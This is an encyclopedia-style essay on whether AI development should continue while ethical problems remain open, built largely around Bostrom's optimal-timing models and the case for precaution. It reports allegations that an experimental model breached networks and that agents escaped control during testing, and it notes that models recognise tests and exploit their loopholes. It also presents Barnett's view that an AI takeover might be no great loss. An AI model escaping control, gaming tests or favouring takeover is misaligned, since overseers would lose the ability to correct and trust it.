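# Whether AI Development Should Continue Despite Unresolved Ethical Problems

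## What the question is and which problems are unresolved

Companies keep building more capable artificial intelligence (AI) while several basic moral questions about it have no accepted answer. People disagree about whether anyone can control such systems, whose values the systems should serve, who has the right to expose everyone else to the dangers, and whether people can wrong a machine. Whether development should continue in the meantime is a question for both ethics and public policy. Proposed answers range from building faster to never building the most powerful systems.

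Disputes of this sort are about a century old. The philosopher Silk recounts in *Should AI Development Be Stopped?* (2023) that critics in the 1920s and 1930s blamed science for lost jobs and widening inequality and called for moratoriums on research, which never came. The argument over AI reached a wide public in spring 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's founding researchers, left Google and began to warn about the technology. Later that year, governments met at Bletchley Park in England and set up a regular scientific review of the risks. The second edition of that review, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in rules that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

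### The technology and its vocabulary

Most of the argument concerns general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can write text and software, operate a computer and do many other tasks. Older systems did one job, such as ranking search results. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them.

Developers train such a model rather than programming it line by line. In pre-training, they run enormous amounts of data through a network, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, whenever the output is wrong. In post-training, they refine the model, for example by rewarding answers that human raters like. A company can then release the model as a service on computers it controls, or publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". According to Bengio and colleagues,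 developing a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars at the start of 2026. As a result, there are few frontier companies.

A model's behaviour comes from training, so developers cannot look up in advance what it will do. *Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits its developers intend. It can fail in at least two ways. Developers may reward a poor stand-in for what they want. For example, a system rewarded for answers that people rate highly may learn to flatter its users. Even with a good stand-in, the model may learn a goal that fits every training example but differs from the intended one in a new situation.

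*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. One possible route to it is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) describes cheap machines that could replace almost all human labour, including scientific research, with early versions quickly building better ones. The paper examines what would follow from this prospect but does not argue that it is likely.

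*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control, or human extinction. People could cause such harm deliberately, say by using a model to design a pathogen, or AI systems could cause it themselves. Ethics Unwrapped's *Techno Optimist or AI Doomer* quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who worries that machines trying to expand their computing capacity would want the land people live on and treat human protest as a nuisance.

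As of December 2026, general-purpose AI systems write software, work through long tasks with little supervision and produce original mathematics. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and a group of independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checkers, as Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The same kind of ability also creates risks. *AISN #87* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI have separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that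 protects the internet, and that the US government issued a statement about the discoveries on 2 December.

### The open problems

Most accounts of the unresolved problems put control first. According to 15 US states demanding an explanation from OpenAI, one of the company's experimental models broke into several computer networks in July 2026, ending with a days-long breach at Hugging Face, another AI company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that its officials admitted to losing control of the company's AI agents (systems that act with limited human oversight) more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). Even if all these allegations are true, the breach ended, and researchers reserve the term "loss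 of control scenario" for a situation with no clear way to regain control. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet cause such a situation, but their evidence predates December 2025, and the models have advanced considerably since then.

Even if developers could control an AI system perfectly, someone would still have to choose what it should do, and a developer, a user, a religious community and a national electorate may each want something different. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a planner who must weigh the welfare of farm animals against many people's wish for cheap meat. An AI system advising that planner needs some weighting of the two, and its makers cannot determine the correct one through engineering tests.

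Another unresolved problem is how the risks and benefits of AI are distributed. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If superintelligence carries a risk of human extinction, she shares that risk without having agreed to it. They argue that fairness then requires that she also share the benefits if things go well. They generalise this into a "Risk Compensation Principle", which says that policy should consider compensating people for being exposed to the risk, because people who die can't be compensated afterwards.

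Concentration of power is a separate worry because it could happen even if AI systems work exactly as their owners wish. A government today needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate. With automated surveillance and security, it might need far fewer of them, and could then take more of the national output and control citizens more closely. A company or state that built superintelligence well before others might gain a lead that nobody could close.

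Early evidence on job losses is mixed. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Some economists expect new jobs to make up for those lost, while others expect lower employment and wages.

Other harms are already occurring. Silk cites discriminatory bias and predictive policing, the use of software to forecast crime, as current problems with AI, though he documents neither. Deception is better documented. Criminals use AI-generated material for scams, blackmail and fake sexual images of real people, but Bengio and colleagues note that systematic data on how common and severe this abuse is remain scarce.

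The last problem concerns the AI systems themselves. A being has *moral status* if its interests matter for its own sake, as a dog's do. If some artificial minds had moral status, ordinary commerce could lead to their mistreatment. Bostrom and colleagues describe a world in which countries that protect digital workers lose business to countries that don't, until the protections disappear everywhere.

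### What "unresolved" can mean

People sometimes say that AI development should wait until the ethical problems are settled. This demand amounts to different policies depending on why a problem is still open.

Some of the unresolved problems are research questions, whose answers don't depend on anyone's politics. Examples are whether a given method keeps a powerful system within its limits and whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Several developers could not rule out the latter in 2025 and released new models with extra safeguards. (A *safeguard* is any technical, organisational or legal measure meant to prevent or limit harm from an AI system.) A pause to answer such questions could end, although nobody can name the date, and somebody would have to define beforehand what counts as an answer. Passing a test may not be enough because, as Bengio and colleagues observe,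 it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. If safety researchers need more capable models than they already have to make progress, a complete halt would also delay the answers.

Others are disagreements about values, such as how to weigh animals' interests against diners' or how fast AI development should go. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish the wish that humanity eventually realise the technology's potential from the wish that this happen soon enough for people now alive to enjoy it. Both wishes favour progress, but someone who cares mostly about the first can be more patient than someone who hopes that advanced medicine will save a parent. These two people could agree on every fact and still want different speeds, so waiting for them to agree might mean waiting forever. If such disagreements can be settled at all, "settled"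 has to mean something weaker than agreement, such as a decision by a procedure that the losing side accepts as fair.

Some disagreements about values do shrink when circumstances change. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, about six doublings, 5% of output would pay every person alive a basic income of $40,000 a year. People who now quarrel bitterly over redistribution might think 5% hardly worth fighting about. But growth can ease only disputes over goods that money buys, not a dispute over whether to take the gamble that is supposed to produce the money.

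Enforcement problems are different because the ethical answer is already known. Nobody defends blackmail with faked sexual images, and few would defend a company that hides a serious accident from the authorities. Yet California alleges, in a complaint that Smalley quotes, that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. Much of what frontier companies do about risk is also voluntary. In 2025, twelve of them published or updated a *safety framework*, a policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, but only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into law. Resolving these problems takes a statute, a regulator with a budget, or the will to use them, so waiting for a resolution means waiting for a legislature. More moral philosophy would not help. Halting new models would also do little about scams and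 faked images, since people already have the systems that produce them.

Several problems involve both questions of fact and questions of value. Research can address how many jobs will disappear, but what society owes the people who held them depends on values. Moral status may be the hardest problem to classify, because nobody knows whether research could ever show that a machine has experiences. Even if it did, people would still have to decide how much the machine's interests should count.

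The stakes of going ahead too early also depend on whether people can undo the mistake. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, because users keep their copies and can strip out the safeguards. Knowledge is even harder to take back. Bostrom and colleagues consider the possibility that superintelligence will lead to the invention of a weapon that could destroy humanity and that, once known, is cheap and easy to build. Extinction is permanent, and a regime that no longer needs its citizens' cooperation might be nearly permanent. Delay is easier to reverse, since a company can train next year the model it did not train this year, except for people who die in the meantime of a disease that the model might have helped cure.

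### The options on one scale

At least six policies are under discussion, although public debate tends to sort people into techno-optimists and doomers. The policies differ in which activity they would stop (research, training, release or use) and in what would end the restriction.

| Option | Research | Training of frontier models | Release | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | Expands | Speeds up | As soon as a product is ready | Spreads as fast as demand allows |
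| Continue with safeguards | Continues | Continues, under safety rules | Waits if a model fails a required check | Continues, with some uses off limits |
| Pace | Safety work continues; capability work slows | Slows without halting | New models arrive at longer intervals | Continues |
| Pause for a fixed time | Continues on existing models | Stops above a set level until a date | No new models above that level | Existing models stay available |
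| Ban until conditions are met | Safety work continues; capability work may stop | Stops above a set level, with no end date | No new models above that level | Existing models usually stay available |
| Never build | Work aimed at the forbidden kind of AI stops | Stops for good, for that kind | Nothing to release | Other AI remains in use |

A *moratorium* is a halt to a defined kind of AI development, either for a set time (a fixed pause) or until stated conditions are met (a conditional ban). *Pacing* means deliberately slowing capability gains, without halting them, so that safety work can keep up. The rows are simplified, and real proposals sometimes fit two of them. A person can also hold positions from different rows for different technologies, such as wanting a permanent ban on superintelligence and faster work on software that reads medical scans.

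Continuing with safeguards can take many forms. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* proposes a strategy that relies on reducing uncertainty and on resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb shocks and recover from them. Another form is to have officials inspect each model before its public release, and in 2026 the United States moved some way towards this. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after a preview limited to "trusted partners" at the government's request so that officials could assess what the model could do (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #77*, 2026). The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, out of concern about their use in cyberattacks. Both interventions restricted release but not training. This matters for control because a trained but unreleased model can still do damage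 during testing, which is when California says OpenAI's agents got loose.

The effect of a conditional ban depends on how its condition is worded. The 2023 letter, which Silk quotes, asked developers to hold off on powerful systems until "we are confident" that the technology will do good and that people can manage its dangers. Researchers could in principle report on whether the risks are manageable, but whether the effects are positive depends on whose gains and losses count. The condition also does not specify who "we" are.

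## The case from progress and the cost of delay

Supporters of continuing AI development argue that waiting is dangerous too. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease, and a cure that arrives after their deaths can't help them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most exact version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He works out how long people now alive should want to wait, given the chance that superintelligence kills them and the near certainty that something else eventually will. He compares their situation to that of a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether and when to have a risky operation. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which critics often use to describe building superintelligence.

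### What a delay costs

Bostrom expects that a superintelligence that did what its makers intended could speed up biology enough to cure diseases and reverse ageing. It could also help governments avoid wars and counter engineered pandemics, so it would remove some catastrophic risks while adding its own. The economic case is more conventional. Clancy's *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024) estimates that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year, through higher incomes and better health. If AI makes research much faster, each year without it means forgoing large benefits of this kind.

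Faster growth might even be safer. In a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which both Bostrom and Clancy describe, humanity is living through a "time of perils", when it can build weapons capable of destroying itself but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Growth makes each year of this period more dangerous but also ends it sooner, and in some versions of the model the second effect outweighs the first.

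The AI researcher Matthew Barnett uses these lost gains to argue against a pause. He says that if a pause delayed major medical discoveries by ten years, around a billion people alive today could die early. That number is too high. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people die from all causes in ten years, and no medicine would reach every one of them. But even a tenth of that is 62 million people, so the lower figure does not refute his argument. Barnett thinks delay is reasonable for someone who puts the chance of extinction above about 50%, but that people who put it below about 15% would serve their own interests better by speeding up.

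It is less clear that a delay *harms* the people who die waiting. Those who think it does compare a legal ban to stopping a surgeon at gunpoint. Their opponents reply that a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure has harmed nobody, because the patients die of the disease. A ban is more like stopping the surgeon than like retiring, because the state would be using force. But the surgeon's operation endangers only a patient who has agreed to it. If a drug company's experiments might poison a whole city, a government that stops them also delays the drug, and few people would accuse it of harming the patients. Appealing to harm therefore can't settle the matter until somebody has estimated the danger.

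Barnett's complaint fits a general rule, the *proactionary principle*, which the philosopher Max More proposed in 2004 as a rival to the *precautionary principle* (a family of rules that allow protective action against serious threats before anyone has proved the harm). More asked people who propose a restriction to count all the harm it would do, including the inventions it would prevent, and to show that its benefits outweigh that harm. The sociologist Steve Fuller and the lawyer Veronika Lipińska went further in *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014). They want the state to encourage risky experiments and to compensate the people harmed by them.

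More's rule is hard to fault as a way of counting harms, since a policy that ignores half the harm it does is a bad policy. But it works best as a guide to action where people can learn from their mistakes, and extinction would leave no one to learn or to be compensated.

### Launch now or never

The conclusions of Bostrom's 2026 paper depend on whose interests count. He adopts a *person-affecting view*, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. He sets aside the *impersonal view*, which also counts possible future people, so losing the future is a loss in itself.

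His simplest model allows a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Without it, he gives the average person 40 more years, which is roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he supposes that medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and 1/0.0007 is roughly 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

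(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%.

The break-even risk depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33%, or 67% if those lives were also twice as good. The model also gives everyone the long life. If only one person in a hundred received 1,400 years and the rest kept their 40, the average would be under 54 years and the break-even risk would drop to about 25%. Bostrom says that questions about who benefits, as opposed to when, fall outside his paper.

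An average also doesn't show how deaths and extra years of life are distributed. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader pointed out that the average is the same whether the launch has a 97% chance of killing everyone or is certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% their 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second deal monstrous, but the reader argued that it is, if anything, better than the first, since the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replied that the model was only meant to show when life expectancy goes up, and that calling such a risk "acceptable" would be misleading, although his own table headings use that word. He added that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances, and might therefore object more to the certain killing of most people than to an equal gamble for all.

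### How long to wait

Nobody has to choose between today and never, and the patient may do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon. In the second model, people die at a yearly rate m₀ before the launch and at a much lower rate m₁ after a successful one. The chance that a launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate k as safety research advances, so after t years it is p₀e^(−kt). According to the paper's first appendix, a launch at time t gives the average person this many more years:

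E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−kt))/m₁

The part before the plus sign is the time people live while waiting. The rest is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the long life that follows. To find the best date, set the slope of E(t) to zero. The answer is to wait until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

and then launch. If the risk is already lower than that, the best wait is zero.

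The formula compares two effects of waiting another year. Some people die just before the cure arrives, and the launch becomes somewhat safer for everybody else. While the risk is high, safety research removes a lot of it each year, so waiting does more good than harm. As the risk shrinks, research removes less of it each year, but people keep dying at the same rate, so at some point waiting longer does more harm than good.

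If m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and the starting risk is 50%, then k = 0.1 gives a threshold of about 19% and a wait of about 9.5 years. With k = 0.5, the threshold is under 5% and the wait is about 4.8 years. With k = 0.01, the threshold is 69%, which is above the starting risk, so the best plan is to launch immediately. Bostrom's tables give different waits, 9.4 years for a 10% yearly cut in risk and 3.9 years for a 50% cut, because he expresses progress as the percentage of the risk that disappears each year, which is not quite the same as k.

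With k = 0.1, people wait nearly a decade and then still launch at a risk of almost one in five. With k = 0.01, the failure of safety research becomes a reason to hurry, even at a 50% risk of killing everyone. This follows from the assumptions, because if 2.5% of people die each year and research removes only 1% of the danger a year, waiting loses more of the present population than it saves.

### Impatience, caution and the worst off

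The first two models treat a year of life in the 27th century as equal to next year. Many people care less about a benefit the further off it is, even if they are sure to get it, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, the 1,400 years are worth about 33, and the 40 years about 18. The break-even risk for launching now rather than never therefore falls from the famous 97% to about 44%, a larger drop than most of the philosophical objections produce.

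Bostrom reports how discounting changes the wait. He then also assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, and finally that people are cautious about gambling with their lifespans, so each additional year is worth a little less than the one before. The table shows the best wait for a starting risk of 50%, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
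|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Caution about gambling with lifespan | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

The assumptions hardly matter if safety research goes quickly, but if it goes slowly, the best delay ranges from none to 29 years depending on them. Discounting usually favours delay because it reduces the value placed on the benefits of launching. But if life after the launch would be far better than life now, discounting can favour launching earlier, because an impatient person wants that better life to start soon.

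The best launch date also differs from person to person. A 75-year-old with cancer may die waiting for a safer launch that a healthy 25-year-old would probably live to see. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier date because they have less to lose and less time. If policy gives extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice require, the best date for society becomes earlier.

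One objection to this is that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life, so further years add little. The young would then have the stronger claim, and it is in their interest to wait. Bostrom rejects this objection. He thinks people undervalue long lives because old age is now so often painful and lonely, and he cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

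That is a good answer about the value of old people's lives, but it does not show that an early launch would help the poor. A villager who shares the risk gains from speed only if the medicine reaches her, so the argument for launching early to help the worst off works only if a policy first secures her share.

### Pausing late and pausing badly

Bostrom's more elaborate model divides the wait into the years before anyone can build the system and a deliberate pause between building it and releasing it at scale. He assumes that safety work goes fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. He summarizes the resulting strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The best plan is usually to pause for some months or a few years just before release, and in many cases also to hurry through the earlier years to get there.

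He assumes the burst of safety progress without measuring it. He also assumes that all the danger from the system arises at the moment of release, which fits badly with the alleged breach of Hugging Face by an experimental model. If a system can escape while its makers are still studying it, the pause is itself dangerous, and rushing towards it looks less attractive.

In a further version, researchers test the system repeatedly during the pause, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four tests out of five. Even tests this crude improve the outcome, because developers can launch earlier if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. The tests would help less with a system that recognises them and behaves well during them.

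Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than no pause, so he does not conclude that governments should impose one. It might come too early and use up the public's patience. It might exempt the military, which would shift the work to a setting with less openness and more interest in weapons. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that capabilities jump when it ends. Enforcement might require a surveillance system that remains after it is no longer needed, or a temporary halt might become permanent. He is most comfortable with a leading developer pausing to use its own lead for safety work, since such a pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he notes that these leads last only a few months.

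One commenter objected that much of this list describes failed pauses, which is not an argument against a pause that works. The objection is fair for secret cheating and work that moves abroad, but it does not apply to the surveillance apparatus or the permanent ban, because those dangers are greatest when the pause succeeds.

### If future people count

On the impersonal view, ordinary deaths, however sad, do not end humanity's future, because other people are born. Only extinction or an equally final disaster would. The same formula applies, but m₀ now stands for the yearly risk of extinction from causes other than AI, and m₁ is close to zero if superintelligence would remove those dangers. Suppose the other risks come to 0.1% a year, or nearly 10% over a century. For a starting risk of 50%, the best waiting times are as follows.

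| Speed of safety progress (k) | Only existing people count | Future people count too |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | None | About 170 years |
| 0.1 | About 9.5 years | About 39 years |
| 0.5 | About 4.8 years | About 11 years |

The two views differ most when safety research is slow, because someone who cares only about existing people then gives up on waiting, while someone who cares about the whole future waits for generations. The 39 years would fall back to 9.5 only if the extinction risk from other causes were about 2.4% a year, or roughly 90% over a century, which few people believe.

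McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, reached a similar result by a rougher method. He guessed that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. On those numbers, a year's delay reduces the total risk unless other dangers add more than one point during that year. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards add about 0.0001 points. Engineered pathogens and other new technologies are a more serious risk, and a war or a stockpile of unused computing power could also make a later launch more dangerous. McAleese admits that his figures are guesses, but they could be far off and natural hazards would still not be a reason to hurry.

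Most people probably hold neither view purely. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a starting risk of 20% that fell by 10% a year, purely selfish people did best to wait eight months, with a life expectancy of 1,120 years. People willing to make the sacrifice waited 11 years, which reduced their life expectancy to 1,008 years and the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%. The wait grew by at least four years in every case in the commenter's table. This result is the most damaging to the case for speed because it assumes only that people would give up a tenth of an enormous lifespan for their descendants' survival.

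Barnett makes another argument against the impersonal case for delay. He argues that an asteroid would end all civilisation, whereas an AI takeover would replace one civilisation with another that might contain as much worth caring about. In his view, people who call that replacement a total loss are favouring their own species. His critics answer that he has no evidence that an AI civilisation would be worth anything, and he replies that they have no evidence that it would be worthless. Equal ignorance on both sides would still be a poor reason to go faster, because the replacement would be permanent and people can keep investigating while they wait.

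### Whose wishes the model counts

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's paper reckless. He is struck that Bostrom, whose earlier work helped make the far future a subject for ethics, now sets it aside. In 2003 Bostrom had argued that, on an impersonal view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction. Häggström calls the passage that limits the paper to existing people a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom answer objections to his conclusions by saying that they follow from an assumption and are not recommendations.

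He also complains that the model replaces what people want with a measure of how long and how well they live. He suggests that if you asked ordinary people what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, they would not say 95%, 20%, or even 1%, but would find the question absurd. For Häggström, the paper's worst omission is that it never mentions consent.

Bostrom answered similar criticisms from readers in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it deserves some weight in a mixed view, and that working out one component at a time is a normal way to do ethics. He also thinks it describes government behavior better than the impersonal view does, since governments spend far more on present citizens than on people who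 might live thousands of years from now. As for consent, a doctor can set out the odds of an operation and still leave the decision to the patient.

This is a reasonable defence of the method, and the paper says that it implies no particular policy. But Häggström's charge is partly fair, because the paper's conclusion presents the comparison with surgery as the right one without adding "if only existing people matter".

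There is little evidence about what people want. One commenter cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked in the simplest way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. This is evidence against the idea that everyone is privately devoted to the distant future, but it doesn't show that people would accept a one-in-five chance of dying next year along with their children.

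Bostrom considers love for others but argues that it roughly cancels out, because grandparents who want a delay for their grandchildren's sake are matched by grandchildren who want speed for their grandparents' sake. That may be right within families. But existing people also hope that humanity, their language, or their faith will continue after them, and no opposite wish cancels that hope. A person-affecting theory that counted people's hopes as well as their years of life would support more caution than Bostrom's does.

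### Medicine without superintelligence

The argument so far has assumed that people can have either superintelligence or today's death rate. Several readers objected that more limited AI might produce much of the medical progress by itself. If so, the deaths attributable to a delay are only those that superintelligence would have prevented and more limited AI would not, rather than all deaths in the meantime.

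In the formula, with k = 0.1 and a starting risk of 50%, halving the death rate before launch lengthens the best wait from 9.5 years to about 16. Cutting it by nine-tenths lengthens the wait to about 34 years. Similarly, Bostrom says that if people became confident that medicine would soon slow age-related decline by 90%, it might make sense to launch 50 years from now. In his fuller model, with 3% discounting, a collapse in the death rate lengthens the best pause only modestly, because most of the safety gains come early and impatience makes further waiting less worthwhile.

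He does not estimate how likely such medicine is. He doubts that near-superintelligent systems would cut death rates quickly, since new treatments have to pass long trials and then reach billions of people. Yet in his models the death rate plunges as soon as superintelligence succeeds. A superintelligence might find a way around slow trials, but he would need to argue for that.

In the comments, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify later dates, but said this progress has been slow and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He takes this as another reason to pause as late as possible. He also warned that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen during a long wait. If people could somehow become safe both individually and collectively, he wrote, even the person-affecting view would favour a much slower pace.

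Nobody knows how far the useful part of AI can be separated from the dangerous part. Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that helpful and harmful techniques lie too close together to keep apart for long, and that any separation would probably break down within a decade. Frontier AI gives his view some support, because the systems that do original mathematics are general-purpose. But most proposals for a pause would leave existing models in use, and those models could go on helping medical researchers. Barnett's complaint is weaker to the extent that medicine can do without the next generation of models.

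### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones imagines a planner who can run a form of AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The planner can switch it off at any time and keep the wealth. In his basic model, the best time to do so is when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the extinction risk. The value of life rises as people get richer, because each extra car or holiday adds less to their well-being, while being alive to enjoy what they have matters more.

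Suppose that AI delivers growth of 10% a year at an extinction risk of 1% a year, and that a year of life is initially worth six years of consumption. A planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that each doubling adds the same amount, that takes 40 years. By then, consumption has grown about 55-fold and the cumulative risk of extinction is 33%. If the benefits of extra consumption shrink faster (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, a common choice in economics), the planner should stop after four and a half years, with a cumulative risk of about 4%. Both assumptions are reasonable, and the data do not clearly favour either.

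According to Bostrom's summary, the tolerable risk rises greatly when Jones assumes that AI reduces death rates as well as raising incomes. Extra consumption loses its value to people much sooner than extra years of life do. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mainly on medical progress, and income growth is unlikely to justify that risk for someone who doubts AI will deliver the medical benefits.

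Clancy examined a similar problem in biology, where faster science brings better health but may also help someone to engineer a deadly virus. If extinction is ruled out, he finds that faster science is worth it unless the new dangers kill more than about 0.15% of people a year, and forecasts are well below that. If extinction is possible, the answer depends on whose forecasts one believes. He used forecasts from a tournament in which specialists debated these risks with "superforecasters", people with a strong record of short-term prediction. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but the specialists' forecasts implied a yearly extinction risk 140 times higher than theirs. With the specialists' forecasts, the risk of speeding up science outweighs the gains in one version of his model if the future is worth more than about 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' forecasts,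 the future would have to be worth vastly more.

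## The case for precaution

Clancy's conclusion depended on whose forecasts he used, and Bostrom's formula has the same weakness. If safety research progresses at k = 0.1, it is best under the formula to launch superintelligence at once when the starting risk is 5%, and to wait about nine and a half years when it is 50%. The formula doesn't help someone who can't tell which figure is closer to the truth. The precautionary principle is an attempt to work out what people in that position should do.

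Supporters of precaution usually start from past mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. The possibility that it harmed people's lungs received little weight until scientists proved the connection, which was too late to prevent severe damage.

### A family of rules

There are many precautionary principles, but each has a threat condition (how bad the possible harm must be), a knowledge condition (how good the evidence must be) and a prescribed response. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel calls these parts a "tripod" and treats all of them as adjustable. A strict version would ban any activity that might do irreversible harm. A milder one would require replacing the activity with a feasible alternative once there was some scientific evidence of such harm.

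The two best-known versions are Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which governments adopted, and a statement by 32 scientists, scholars, treaty negotiators and activists, published in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). (SEHN is the Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting.)

| | Rio, Principle 15 | Wingspread |
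|---|---|---|
| Threat | Serious or irreversible damage | Harm to human health or the environment |
| Knowledge | Anything short of full scientific certainty | Some causes and effects not fully established |
| Response | Don't use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Take precautionary measures |
| Burden of proof | Not mentioned | On whoever proposes the activity |
| Procedure | States act according to their capabilities | Open and democratic, and includes those who may be affected |

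If governments applied the Rio Declaration to AI, they could not refuse to make companies report dangerous incidents merely because nobody has proved that AI can cause a catastrophe, but they would have no duty to order an expensive halt. Under the Wingspread statement, companies would have to justify training their next model, and the girl in the Azerbaijani village would be entitled to a say.

Both texts came out of environmental policy, but Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that precaution is now a general principle of international law. They say this principle, combined with the human right to life, obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, even though most of the experts who warn of that risk do not call it likely. They concede that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content. Even if they are right about the law, a duty to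 regulate could mean anything from compulsory testing to a ban.

### Heeding the worse prognosis

The philosopher Hans Jonas supplied much of the theory behind precaution in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, although he never used the term "precautionary principle". Dinneen (2014) explains in *Hans Jonas’s Noble ‘Heuristics of Fear’* that Jonas believed modern technology gives people the power to end humanity and has effects that reach further than anyone can predict. Given such high stakes and poor forecasts, Jonas thought people should "give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss".

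He based this rule on the axiom that nobody may ever gamble with the existence or essence of humanity as a whole, which he admitted he was asserting without proof. He also thought that fear is useful in ethics, because people often discover what they value only when they imagine losing it.

People can act on a pessimistic assumption without believing it. Precaution therefore doesn't require the distorted picture of the world that critics say comes from always believing the pessimists. To set a safe dose for humans, toxicologists usually divide the dose that animals tolerated by 100, though they don't think people are 100 times as sensitive as rats. In the same way, an AI regulator could assume that a model has any dangerous ability it narrowly failed to show in testing.

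The axiom itself is harder to defend. It rules out a one-in-a-billion risk as firmly as a one-in-two risk. It also gives no guidance when humanity might die out either way, for example from a pandemic that AI could have stopped.

Jonas, quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, said it would be unjust to mock the alarmists if things turned out well, since a warning is meant to prevent the disaster. This is fair when people heeded the warning, but some warnings are wrong. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, points out that earlier defenders of worst-case reasoning used genetically modified crops and nuclear power as examples, and that both now look badly dated.

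### Maximin and its conditions

The *maximin* rule in decision theory is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. On its own, this rule is much too cautious. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

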